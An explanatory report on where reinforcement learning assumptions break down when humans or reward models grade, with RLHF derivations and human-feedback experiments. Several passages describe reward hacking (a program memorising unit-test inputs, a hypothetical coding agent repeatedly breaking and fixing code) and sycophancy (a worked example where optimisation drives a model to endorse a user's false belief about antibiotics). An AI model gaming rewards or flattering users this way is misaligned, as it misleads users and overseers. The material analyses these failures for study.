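# Which reinforcement learning assumptions fail when a human is the grader

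## What does reinforcement learning assume, and where does the grader come in?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. The mathematics goes back to work on optimal control in the 1950s and 1960s, and the approach has since been used to build programs that play backgammon and Go, and controllers for nuclear fusion reactors. In a game, the reward comes from the environment, since the rules determine who has won.

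AI companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The reward often has to come from someone's opinion, because no formula measures whether one explanation of a tax form is better than another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pieces of text, and training pushes the model towards text that those people, or a network that imitates their choices, would score highly. OpenAI credited the method when it released ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF as one stage of a training process that has become much longer.

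The grader is the person or model that scores the output of the model being trained. Reinforcement learning theory includes theorems about when an agent will find the best behaviour, and AI safety researchers have used the same theory to predict how trained systems might go wrong, for instance by exploiting a badly chosen reward. Both the theorems and the predictions depend on assumptions about where the reward comes from. These assumptions easily hold when the reward comes from a game of chess, but it is much less obvious that they hold when it comes from a person.

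### The Markov decision process

The theory describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function $r(s, a)$ gives the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The horizon is the number of steps in an episode, which may be infinite. The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi$, which assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to every action in every state.

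The return is the total reward of a whole episode. With an infinite horizon that total can itself be infinite, so the theory usually multiplies a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return that an agent following $\pi$ can expect from that state onwards. Values obey the Bellman equation:

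$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

In words, a state is worth the reward the agent expects now, plus the discounted worth of wherever it lands next. For the best possible policy, the average over actions becomes a maximum:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

In a small example, a factory machine is either good or worn, and each day its operator can run it or service it. The discount factor is ½, which is unrealistically low but keeps the numbers short.

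| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 8 | Good or worn, with probability ½ each |
| Good | Service | 0 | Good |
| Worn | Run | 2 | Worn |
| Worn | Service | 0 | Good |

The first policy is to always run the machine. A worn machine yields a reward of 2 every day forever, so $V(\text{worn}) = 2 + \tfrac12 V(\text{worn})$, which gives $V(\text{worn}) = 4$. For a good machine, $V(\text{good}) = 8 + \tfrac12\big(\tfrac12 V(\text{good}) + \tfrac12 \cdot 4\big)$, which gives $V(\text{good}) = 12$.

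If the operator instead services the machine whenever it is worn, then $V(\text{worn}) = \tfrac12 V(\text{good})$, and solving the two equations gives 12.8 for the good machine and 6.4 for the worn one. Both values are higher than before. Servicing earns nothing that day but is still the right choice, because running the worn machine once more before returning to the servicing policy would be worth only $2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 6.4 = 5.2$.

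An agent that knows the table can also find these values by starting with an estimate of zero for both states and repeatedly applying the maximum form of the equation. The estimates for good and worn are then (8, 2), (10.5, 4) and (11.625, 5.25), and they continue towards (12.8, 6.4). Each round at least halves the largest remaining error because the discount factor is ½.

### What the four assumptions do

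Three assumptions went into that calculation, and a fourth comes in when the agent has to learn the table by trial and error.

The Markov property says that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. When it holds, some optimal policy uses only the current state, which greatly simplifies the problem. Suppose that servicing a machine stops working after the third time. The agent then can't tell from the state "worn" whether servicing will help, and the policy "service when worn" fails for machines that have already been serviced three times. The usual repair is to add the missing history to the state, here a count of past services, which works as long as the agent can observe the count.

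Stationarity means that the transition rule and the rewards do not change over time. Learning methods need this to converge. The standard example is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, one for each action in each state. After every step, it moves one entry part of the way towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimate in the next state. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1, given bounded rewards and a suitable schedule of learning rates (the fraction by which each entry moves). The rates for each entry must sum to infinity while their squares sum to a finite number, which forces the rates towards zero, so new experience counts for less and less.

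Their proof shows why stationarity matters. It treats every experience as a card in a growing deck and constructs an artificial process that replays the cards. As the deck grows, the average rewards and transitions in the replayed process approach those of the real one, so the learned values approach the right ones. This requires all the cards to come from the same environment. If the rewards change halfway through, the deck's averages mix old and new rewards and may describe neither. In the factory, the best policy changes once the daily reward for running a worn machine rises from 2 to above 3.2. The later that change comes, the more slowly an agent with shrinking learning rates will adapt to it.

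Some RLHF systems retrain their model of the grader while the policy is still learning. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out that the agent then learns in a non-stationary environment, and they suggest learning rates that do not vanish. This fix is sensible, but it violates one of the conditions of the convergence theorem.

The assumption of a fixed reward is more basic than either of these, because a policy can only be optimal for a given reward function. Suppose one owner of the factory values a day's output from the worn machine at 2, and another values it at 5. For the first owner, servicing is best, as above. For the second, running the worn machine forever is worth 10 and servicing it only 7. The best policy for the factory therefore depends on which owner's values are used. Lambert makes a related point in *The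 Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of the same textbook. Reinforcement learning assumes that the reward is a function, which returns the same number whenever the same state and action occur, but people's preferences drift with experience. A further problem is whether a group of people has a single reward function at all.

Free exploration matters because an agent cannot learn the value of something it never does. Watkins and Dayan say the most important condition in their theorem is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. They admit that this is a strong condition, but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in such a random environment under a weaker one. Suppose the agent in the factory starts with every estimate at zero, happens to run the worn machine first, and from then on always picks the action with the highest estimate. Its estimate for running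 the machine climbs to 4, but its estimate for servicing stays at zero, so it never learns that servicing was worth 6.4.

Watkins and Dayan's proof covers only the version of Q-learning that stores one entry for each state and action. Labs do not train language models this way, so the theorem does not apply to chatbots. It is useful here because it states the assumptions behind a guarantee of this kind.

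### RLHF on text, step by step

Suppose a user writes, "I've caught a cold. Antibiotics clear colds up in a few days, so how do I get my doctor to prescribe some?" The belief is false, since viruses cause colds and antibiotics do not work on viruses. The assistant can correct the user, or go along with the claim and help with the request.

RLHF starts from a model that can already hold a conversation. A lab first trains a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it on examples of questions with good answers. The result is the base policy, $\pi_0$. The recipe OpenAI published for InstructGPT in 2022 became the standard one. By Lambert's account, its fine-tuning step used roughly 10,000 examples.

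Next comes the human judgement. The base policy writes two or more completions (responses) to the same prompt, and an annotator says which is better. Annotators choose between completions because "which of these two?" is an easier question than "how good is this, as a number?". Reinforcement learning needs a number, though, and the Bradley-Terry model supplies one. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

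$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that annotators will choose each one half the time. If 60% of annotators prefer the response that goes along with the antibiotics claim to the one that corrects it, the model scores the first higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predicted choices.

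The lab then trains a reward model to produce such scores for text that no annotator has seen. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number. For each comparison, training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts. The reward model then serves as the reward function, which the environment supplied in the factory example.

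In the last step the policy writes responses to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left to itself this process tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only an imperfect copy of the annotators and a hard enough push finds its mistakes. So labs add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's distribution away from the base policy. The whole objective, for a given prompt $x$, is

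$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The penalty is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours responses that the base policy would rarely produce. In this report, $\beta$ is the optimisation strength, so a larger $\beta$ makes training push harder towards high reward. Many authors, including Lambert, instead use $\beta$ for the weight on the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ in their formulas keeps the policy closer to the base.

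This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Put both terms under one expectation and define the policy

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first term. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$: take the base policy, multiply the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, and rescale. The missing zero point of the Bradley-Terry scores turns out to do no harm, since adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes $Z(x)$ and nothing else.

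To apply the formula to the antibiotics question, suppose that the base policy corrects the user 80% of the time and agrees the other 20%. Suppose also that the scores differ by the 0.41 above, which corresponds to a 60 to 40 split among annotators.

| Optimisation strength β | Share of responses that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The training objective weighs reward against distance from the base policy and does not require the policy to match the annotators' 60%. At high $\beta$, a mild majority preference leads the policy to give the preferred response almost every time. Real training only approximates $\pi^*$, but it moves the policy in the same direction. The formula also limits what training can reach, because a response with zero probability under the base policy keeps zero probability however high its score. This fits poorly with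 a theory in which the agent should try everything.

### Why the uncertainty sits with the grader

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) formulates text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The transition appends that token to the text. Lambert prefers to treat the whole completion as one action, which makes the episode a single step with no transitions. For a single reply the two descriptions are equivalent, because in the usual setup the reward arrives only when the text is complete and implementations do not discount it.

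A language model's transitions are known exactly. If it writes "antibiotics" after "take", the next state is certain to be the one where the text reads "take antibiotics". A walking robot, by contrast, has to learn how its legs slip on a wet floor, and much of reinforcement learning theory concerns agents in that position. The language model's state also contains the entire text so far, so its transitions satisfy the Markov property. The score is still unknown, so nearly all the uncertainty in the problem, and nearly everything that could violate the assumptions, lies in the grader.

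The number of possible responses is a separate difficulty. Chaudhari and colleagues give the vocabulary of Meta's LLaMA models as 32,000 tokens. At that size there are about $10^{450}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the agent cannot literally meet the requirement that it try everything.

This simple description also covers only one exchange. Once the user replies, the next state depends on what they type, so the user is part of the transitions as well as a possible source of reward. Similarly, when a model searches the web or runs commands on a computer, the next state depends on the results, which become part of the text.

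### Who or what gives the reward

The word "grader" covers several arrangements that behave quite differently.

A live user grades while using the system, by pressing a thumbs-up button or typing a complaint. Kaufmann and colleagues trace direct human reward to work from 2001 and to TAMER, a 2009 system in which a person scored an agent's actions as it learned. In the antibiotics case, the live user is the person with the cold, who holds the false belief, wants the prescription, and may think differently after reading the reply. Such a grader can strain all the assumptions about reward at once.

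A paid annotator reads a stranger's conversation and compares responses, usually under written guidelines. The annotator does not have the cold and may take the time to look up what antibiotics do. Annotators normally work before the policy starts learning or between rounds of training, so the policy has fewer ways to affect them. They still get tired, differ from one another, and are not the people who will eventually use the system. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the people who later evaluate a model may differ from those whose judgements trained the reward model, so the reward function may differ between training and evaluation.

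A frozen reward model satisfies most of the theory's assumptions by construction. It is a fixed function that always returns the same number for the same text. Relative to that function, the process is Markov and stationary, and "optimal" has a definite meaning. However, the theory's guarantees then apply to the model's scores rather than to anybody's approval. The reward model is a proxy reward, a measured score that training optimises in place of what people want. The difficulties with human judgement remain in the data that trained the model and in the gap between the model and the people it imitates.

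A judge model is a language model that follows written instructions for scoring. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt with instructions to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the two answers, and finish with a verdict for one answer or a tie. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a judge can give different verdicts on the same text, though practitioners often switch that randomness off. Otherwise its standards stay the same until somebody changes the model or the prompt. The advantage over a reward model is that the standard is at least partly written down. A lab that worries about the antibiotics case can add an instruction not to reward agreement with false claims, but it would have to test whether the judge applies that instruction reliably. Lambert finds that judge models tend to do worse than dedicated reward models on tests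 of scoring accuracy.

All of these differ from a reward that a program can check. When a model writes code, a unit test runs the code on known inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. The same code gets the same result regardless of the day, anyone's mood, or which lab runs the test, so the theory has a fixed reward function to work with. Labs now put a large and growing share of their training compute into reinforcement learning, much of it on mathematics and programming problems with rewards like these. A unit test can still be a poor proxy, since a program that memorises the test's inputs will pass without solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the proxy but fails at what the proxy was meant to measure.

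A program could grade only part of a reply to the antibiotics question. It could compare the reply with a reference answer stating that antibiotics do nothing against a cold, but it could not check whether a tired and slightly annoyed person would accept the explanation. For that part of the score, the lab still has to ask people, or use a model that imitates them.

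## Do people give feedback the way a fixed reward function would?

Well before ChatGPT, researchers had people train chat programs, virtual dogs and small robots by giving feedback in place of a reward function. Their feedback was not much like the fixed function that reinforcement learning theory assumes.

### A chat program trained by its users

In 2000, researchers at AT&T Labs added reinforcement learning to Cobot, a program that lived in LambdaMOO, an online text world where people met to talk. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic from the newspaper, introducing two users, remarking on the mood of the room, starting a "roll call" (a local word game in which everyone who agrees with a phrase joins in) or staying silent. Any user could reward or punish it with a command. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, reports that over five months the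 program took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users.

Successful reinforcement learning usually raises the average reward, but Cobot's fell even though the program had clearly learned something. Cobot kept separate estimates for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. User M, its most devoted trainer, supplied 594 of the feedback events and loved roll calls. Under the policy it learned for M, Cobot chose them 99% of the time. User S preferred remarks about the room, and Cobot's policy for S gave these a probability of 38%, compared with 11% if it had picked actions at random.

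Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was the wrong measure, for two reasons. One was that people get bored. A feature that delights them when it is new may irritate them a few months later, so the reward the program is trying to maximize changes over time. They based this mostly on their own experience as users and admitted that it was hard to quantify. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a later account, gives some indirect support. When Cobot first offered statistics about people's social lives, interactions with it jumped from 3 to more than 50 per thousand events in the room. The rate later levelled off but stayed above where it had started, so novelty can't explain the whole increase.

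The other reason, which has better evidence, was that users M and S both gave feedback less and less often as Cobot came to do what they wanted. Once it behaved well, they saw no need to keep saying so. Suppose a user at first rewards every roll call with +1, and Cobot starts one on 20% of its turns. The average reward is 0.2 per turn. Later Cobot starts one on 99% of its turns, but the user rewards only one in ten. The average reward falls by half, to about 0.1, even though Cobot does what the user wants about five times as often.

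A learner that records silence as zero will also lower its estimate for the roll call, from 1 towards 0.1. This does no harm if every other action earns less, but it could if some rarer action still gets an enthusiastic response each time. The designer also can't assume that silence has a fixed meaning. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), describes an experiment in which researchers told some trainers that the agent would take silence as approval and others that it would take it as disapproval. The agent learned well only when it interpreted silence the way its trainers had been told it would.

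People cope easily when feedback stops. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student called Allen, whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The praise stops after Allen graduates, but he keeps writing them. An agent that wrote them only to collect praise would give up. Allen took the praise as information about good writing, which is still true when nobody repeats it.

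### Rewards meant as comments

If trainers expect their learners to be like Allen, they may give rewards that would mislead a learner whose aim is to collect them. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner. A path leads up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles are a garden the dog should avoid. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs take one step each, covering every possible move. They responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

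The researchers then added up the feedback each person would have given a dog that walked in a circle: up, up, right, down into the garden, down again, and left to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and the mean was +1.20.

Suppose a trainer praises a dog for every step along the path or out of the garden (+0.5), scolds it for every step into or through the garden (−0.5), and gives it treats when it enters the house (+1).

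| Plan | Feedback at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the house | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +1 | 2.5, and the episode ends |
| Walk one lap | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | 1.0, and the dog is back at the start |

A dog that maximises its return should put off going home. Each lap adds 1.0 and the 2.5 is still available afterwards, so another lap is always worth it if the episode has no length limit and the dog doesn't discount the future. With a discount factor of 0.95, circling for ever is worth 3.69 from the starting tile, while walking straight home is worth 2.28. A dog that looked only at the next response wouldn't circle, because it would never accept the scoldings.

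A learner that reads the feedback as comments on its actions takes the step the trainer marked as correct on each tile, without adding up the scores. On the tile next to the house, going right earned +1 and going down earned −0.5, so the learner goes right and completes the task.

The trainers had judged the scale correctly, since 92% of those in the experiment said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. The problem can arise even if a trainer responds identically on every occasion, which would make the feedback a stationary reward function. Watkins and Dayan's theorem would then guarantee that a Q-learning dog learns to collect as much praise as it can, which in the example means never going home.

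"Comment" is only a rough description, though. When Ho and colleagues grouped the trainers by their patterns of response, 17 fitted the simple rule of rewarding right steps and punishing wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house. A dog could earn rewards from those trainers by pacing back and forth, and their feedback would not show a learner which step was the correct one. Only one person gave feedback suited to a return-maximising learner.

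One objection is that watching 24 different dogs take one step each is unlike training a real dog. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days, with its improvement scripted in advance. On the last day the dog walked the circle. Total feedback for the circle was lower than in the first experiment but still positive on average (+0.67), and 24 of the 37 people gave a positive total.

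Ho, Cushman and colleagues repeated this with a longer run in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). The dog behaved perfectly for seven days before it circled, and by then the mean feedback for circling was +0.19, too small to distinguish from zero. So people do cut their rewards as a learner improves, which removes some of the incentive to circle, but they do it slowly.

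Across three experiments in the same paper, 540 people each taught one of six real learning algorithms. Four of these maximised reward, while two treated the feedback as a signal of what the teacher wanted. Nearly everyone taught their learner to stay on the path. The signal-reading learners usually went on to learn the whole task, while the reward-maximising ones tended to stay on the path collecting praise. People could see this happening but did not reduce their rewards in response. If anything, they gave slightly more to some of the reward-maximising learners. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old.

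Simulated teachers that punished backward steps and gave their large reward only for reaching the house could train all six learners within the limits of the experiment, although some learned faster than others. Reward-maximising learners could therefore learn the task, and the problem was how people chose their rewards. However, each training run lasted only ten short days, and someone who lived with the dog for a year might work out what was going wrong.

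People also use rewards to give instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie ran Q-learning, and the trainers could send positive or negative messages about the whole scene or about one object. Although the trainers were told the messages were feedback, 15 of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it sat on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with the object yet, so the reward could only mean "pick that up next". Q-learning instead credits such a reward to whatever the robot did last.

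On average, 69.8% of each trainer's rewards were positive, and most trainers gave mostly positive rewards from the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still making many mistakes. In a task that ends on success, a steady surplus of praise gives a return-maximising learner another reason to delay finishing. But 17 of the 18 people did teach Sophie to bake the cake, so learning can succeed even when the theory's assumptions fail and its guarantee no longer holds.

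In Thomaz and colleagues' study, the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected trainers to lose interest, as Cobot's did. Trainers said they gave more rewards once they noticed that the rewards were working. Their sessions were short and their pay depended on the result, whereas Cobot's users were volunteers over a five-month period, which gave them more time to lose interest. So feedback can increase or decrease over time, and a correction designed for one setting could make things worse in the other.

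### The same step after good and bad behaviour

People may praise a learner less over time because they get tired, or because they judge each action against what the learner usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) separated these explanations by keeping the action the same and changing the learner's earlier behavior.

Their participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green tiles. In the first two episodes, a "bad" dog walked straight across the green, an "alright" dog took a safe but roundabout route, and a "good" dog took the shortest safe route. In the third episode, every dog took the roundabout route. Participants' feedback for the first step of that episode, on a scale from −50 to 50, depended on how the dog had behaved in the first two.

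| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback for the same step | Advantage in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +6 |
| Alright | −18.3 | 0 |
| Good | −10.8 | −4 |

No function of the state and action alone can produce the middle column. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people give feedback according to the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

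$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and then following the policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the return from following $\pi$ throughout. The difference measures how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

The last column of the table assumes that crossing the green is worth 0, the roundabout route 6 and the best route 10. A dog that always crosses the green has $V = 0$, so the roundabout route has an advantage of $6 - 0 = +6$. The advantage of that same route is $6 - 6 = 0$ for a dog that always takes it, and $6 - 10 = -4$ for a dog that always takes the best route. A trainer can therefore praise an action and later punish it without changing their mind about the task.

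The formula also predicts that praise will fade as the dog learns. If the dog crosses the green nine times out of ten and takes the best route once, then $V = 1$ and the best route has an advantage of 9. When it takes the best route nine times out of ten, $V = 9$ and the advantage is 1. When it always takes the best route, the advantage is zero, and a trainer who follows the formula stops giving praise. Users M and S did roughly this with Cobot.

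The fit is far from exact. The formula gives zero for the "alright" dog, but people gave that dog the harshest response of the three. They may have been punishing it for failing to improve after two rounds of feedback, a factor the advantage function leaves out. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant, and the positive mean for the "bad" group was only narrowly significant. In the longer dog-training experiment, people were still giving about +0.43 for correct steps after a week of perfect behaviour, when the advantage of those steps was zero. The experiments are stronger evidence for the broad claim that feedback depends on the learner's record than for this formula.

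How much this matters depends on the learning algorithm. TAMER, the 2009 system in which a person scores an agent's actions, assumes that feedback depends only on the state and the action. It fits a function $\hat H(s,a)$ to all the feedback so far and takes the action with the highest predicted score. This solves the circling problem because TAMER doesn't add up future feedback, but it handles fading praise badly.

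MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on a small wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to train it to stay still when it saw a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. Shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. One reward was much less than the earlier bursts, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for driving forward.

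Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback $f$ directly to adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the policy:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Any positive feedback makes the action more likely, however small it is compared with earlier feedback. The link to the theory comes from averaging this update over the actions that the policy takes. Each action occurs with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which cancels the denominator and leaves $\alpha \sum_a f \, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. If $f$ equals $Q^\pi(s,a)$, this is the direction that increases the expected return fastest, a standard result called the policy gradient theorem. Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ makes no difference. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0,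 and $V^\pi(s)$ multiplied by 0 is 0. Advantage feedback therefore pushes the policy in the right direction on average.

From this, MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. This guarantee is unusual because the feedback changes throughout training, though the task the trainer has in mind must stay fixed. The trainer's feedback must also match the advantage on average, so the trainer needs a good idea of what the learner usually does and what its actions will lead to. Trainers can do at least part of this, since people's ratings of the dog's ability in the eight-day experiment tracked its true ability very closely.

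People also give feedback late, 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean. The robot trained with the COACH algorithm chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so feedback arrived between 6 and 24 decisions late. To compensate, COACH credited feedback to the decision six steps earlier and spread some of it further back. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, although its trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked.

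COACH's guarantee also depends on the trainer giving advantage feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, accept the argument for this kind of feedback but point out that a trainer might give another kind. If the trainer reports the immediate reward of each step, or marks steps as right or wrong, COACH can settle on a poor policy because it behaves as if the discount factor were 1. In their example, going left eventually yields about 14 and going right yields 10 much sooner. An agent with a discount factor below 0.6 should go right, but COACH goes left.

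E-COACH, a proposed variant of COACH, comes with a proof that it converges for all three kinds of feedback. For right-or-wrong marks, the proof assumes that the agent goes on earning 1 for every correct step forever. The garden path has only four correct steps before the episode ends, so a dog that took a few laps first could earn more than one that went straight home. The proof doesn't cover that case, which is the one the dog experiments studied.

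### How much applies to people comparing texts?

Some of these problems disappear when the grader is an annotator comparing two replies to the same prompt rather than a dog trainer.

A learner can circle only if it can return to an earlier state and collect reward again. In the standard RLHF recipe, the policy writes one reply, receives one score, and the episode ends. Ho and colleagues note that when a task consists of a single choice, a learner behaves the same whether it treats feedback as an incentive or as a comment. Circling becomes a risk again if a lab rewards the separate steps of a long task. A coding agent that gained more reward for fixing a bug than it lost for introducing one would do best by repeatedly breaking and repairing the program.

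Comparisons also remove much of the dependence on the learner's record. Suppose that an annotator reacts to a reply $y$ according to $Q(x,y) - V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the quality that recent models have led them to expect. When they compare two replies, the difference is

$$\big[Q(x,y_1) - V(x)\big] - \big[Q(x,y_2) - V(x)\big] = Q(x,y_1) - Q(x,y_2)$$

and the expectation cancels. If models improve and annotators become harder to please, their choices between two given replies need not change at all.

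Star ratings and thumbs-up buttons lack this protection. Suppose replies are worth 5 on average in January and 8 in June, and users give three stars to a reply that is average for the month. A reply worth 6 earns four stars in January, and a reply worth 8 earns three stars in June. A reward model trained on both months together would learn to prefer the worse reply. The problem of silence also returns with buttons, since a satisfied user can close the window without clicking one. A paid annotator has to answer every question, as the people in the dog experiments did.

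Comparisons do not protect against a change in what people want. In the antibiotics example, 60% of annotators prefer the reply that goes along with the user's false belief. Suppose that after a public health campaign only 40% do. The gap between the two replies' scores goes from +0.41 to −0.41. If the lab pools equal amounts of old and new data, the annotators appear to be evenly split and the gap is zero. The old, new and pooled datasets lead to very different models, given the same base policy as before and an optimisation strength of 10.

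| Data used to train the reward model | Score gap in favour of agreeing | Share of replies that agree with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | +0.41 | 94% |
| Both periods pooled | 0 | 20% |
| After the campaign | −0.41 | 0.4% |

The pooled reward model leaves the policy unchanged, which suits neither group of annotators. The lab could detect the problem from the pooled data only if it had kept the dates.

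Inconsistency differs from drift, although both make annotators look unreliable. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for people contradicting themselves. A person who picks the first reply six times out of ten, in a random pattern, is stationary, and the lab only needs more data to learn the 60%. Drift means that the 60% itself is changing, so more data from a period when the rate was different doesn't help.

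Order effects and tiredness fall in between. Suppose annotators favour whichever reply appears first, so that the first of two equally good replies wins 73% of the time. If the true gap is 0.41, the agreeing reply wins about 80% of comparisons when it appears first and 36% when it appears second. If the order is random, it wins 58% overall, which gives a fitted gap of 0.32. The reward model still ranks the two replies correctly but underestimates the difference. Without randomising, the fitted gap would depend on which reply the lab usually put first, and the model could rank the pair wrongly.

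Likewise, if tired annotators pick at random half the time, a 60% preference becomes 55%. The fitted gap falls from 0.41 to 0.20, and at an optimisation strength of 10 the policy agrees with the user 65% of the time instead of 94%. The lab has unintentionally halved its effective optimisation strength. Tiredness does more harm if it makes people take shortcuts, such as choosing the longer reply, because the reward model will then learn the shortcut.

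Boredom doesn't affect a judge model's scores, but replacing the model with a newer version can change its standards for every prompt at once. A lab that runs its own judge knows when this happens and can score its old replies again, but a lab that uses another company's model over the internet may not know that the company has updated it if the name stays the same. An easy precaution is to have the judge score the same set of replies every week, with its randomness switched off. Any change in the scores then means that the judge has changed. This check is harder to run on people, who may remember the scores they gave last time.

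### Following a moving target

Theorists measure the cost of drift with a stricter kind of regret. Ordinary regret compares the learner with the best single policy for the whole period. Dynamic regret compares it with the best action at each moment:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, r_t(a_t^*) - r_t(a_t) \,\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward function in round $t$, $a_t$ is the learner's action and $a_t^*$ is the best action in that round. Suppose that a user wants Coke for 500 days and Sprite for the next 500, and that each correct drink earns 1. An assistant that always brings Coke earns 500. No other fixed choice does better, so its ordinary regret is zero. Its dynamic regret is 500, which is closer to how the user would see it.

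In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) count the rounds in which such an assistant acts wrongly. They assume that the user's preferences stay constant except for at most $K$ sudden switches over $T$ rounds. They prove that an assistant that ignores what the user says after it acts makes mistakes in proportion to $T$, while one that updates its memory after the first mistake following each switch makes about $K$ mistakes in total. In the Coke example, the first assistant makes 500 mistakes and the second makes one.

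If the assistant never takes in the user's reaction, it has the same information whether the switch came on day 100, on day 500 or not at all, so it can't adjust to the switch. The linear loss is a worst case, since a switch on the last day would cause very little loss. Asking questions beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because an assistant that is sure about the Coke has no reason to ask.

Asking questions helps when the assistant knows it is unsure. Liang and colleagues show that each well-chosen question with $m$ possible answers divides the chance of a mistake by about $m$. If 300 of 1,000 rounds are unclear, asking three yes-or-no questions in each of them would leave at most about 38 mistakes.

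The figure of $K$ mistakes depends on very informative feedback. The user in the proof says something like "Actually, I like Sprite most now", which reveals that the preference has changed and what the new favourite is. If the user only said "wrong", an assistant with ten drinks to choose from might make up to nine mistakes before finding the new favourite. An assistant that replies in text has far too many possible replies to try them one by one.

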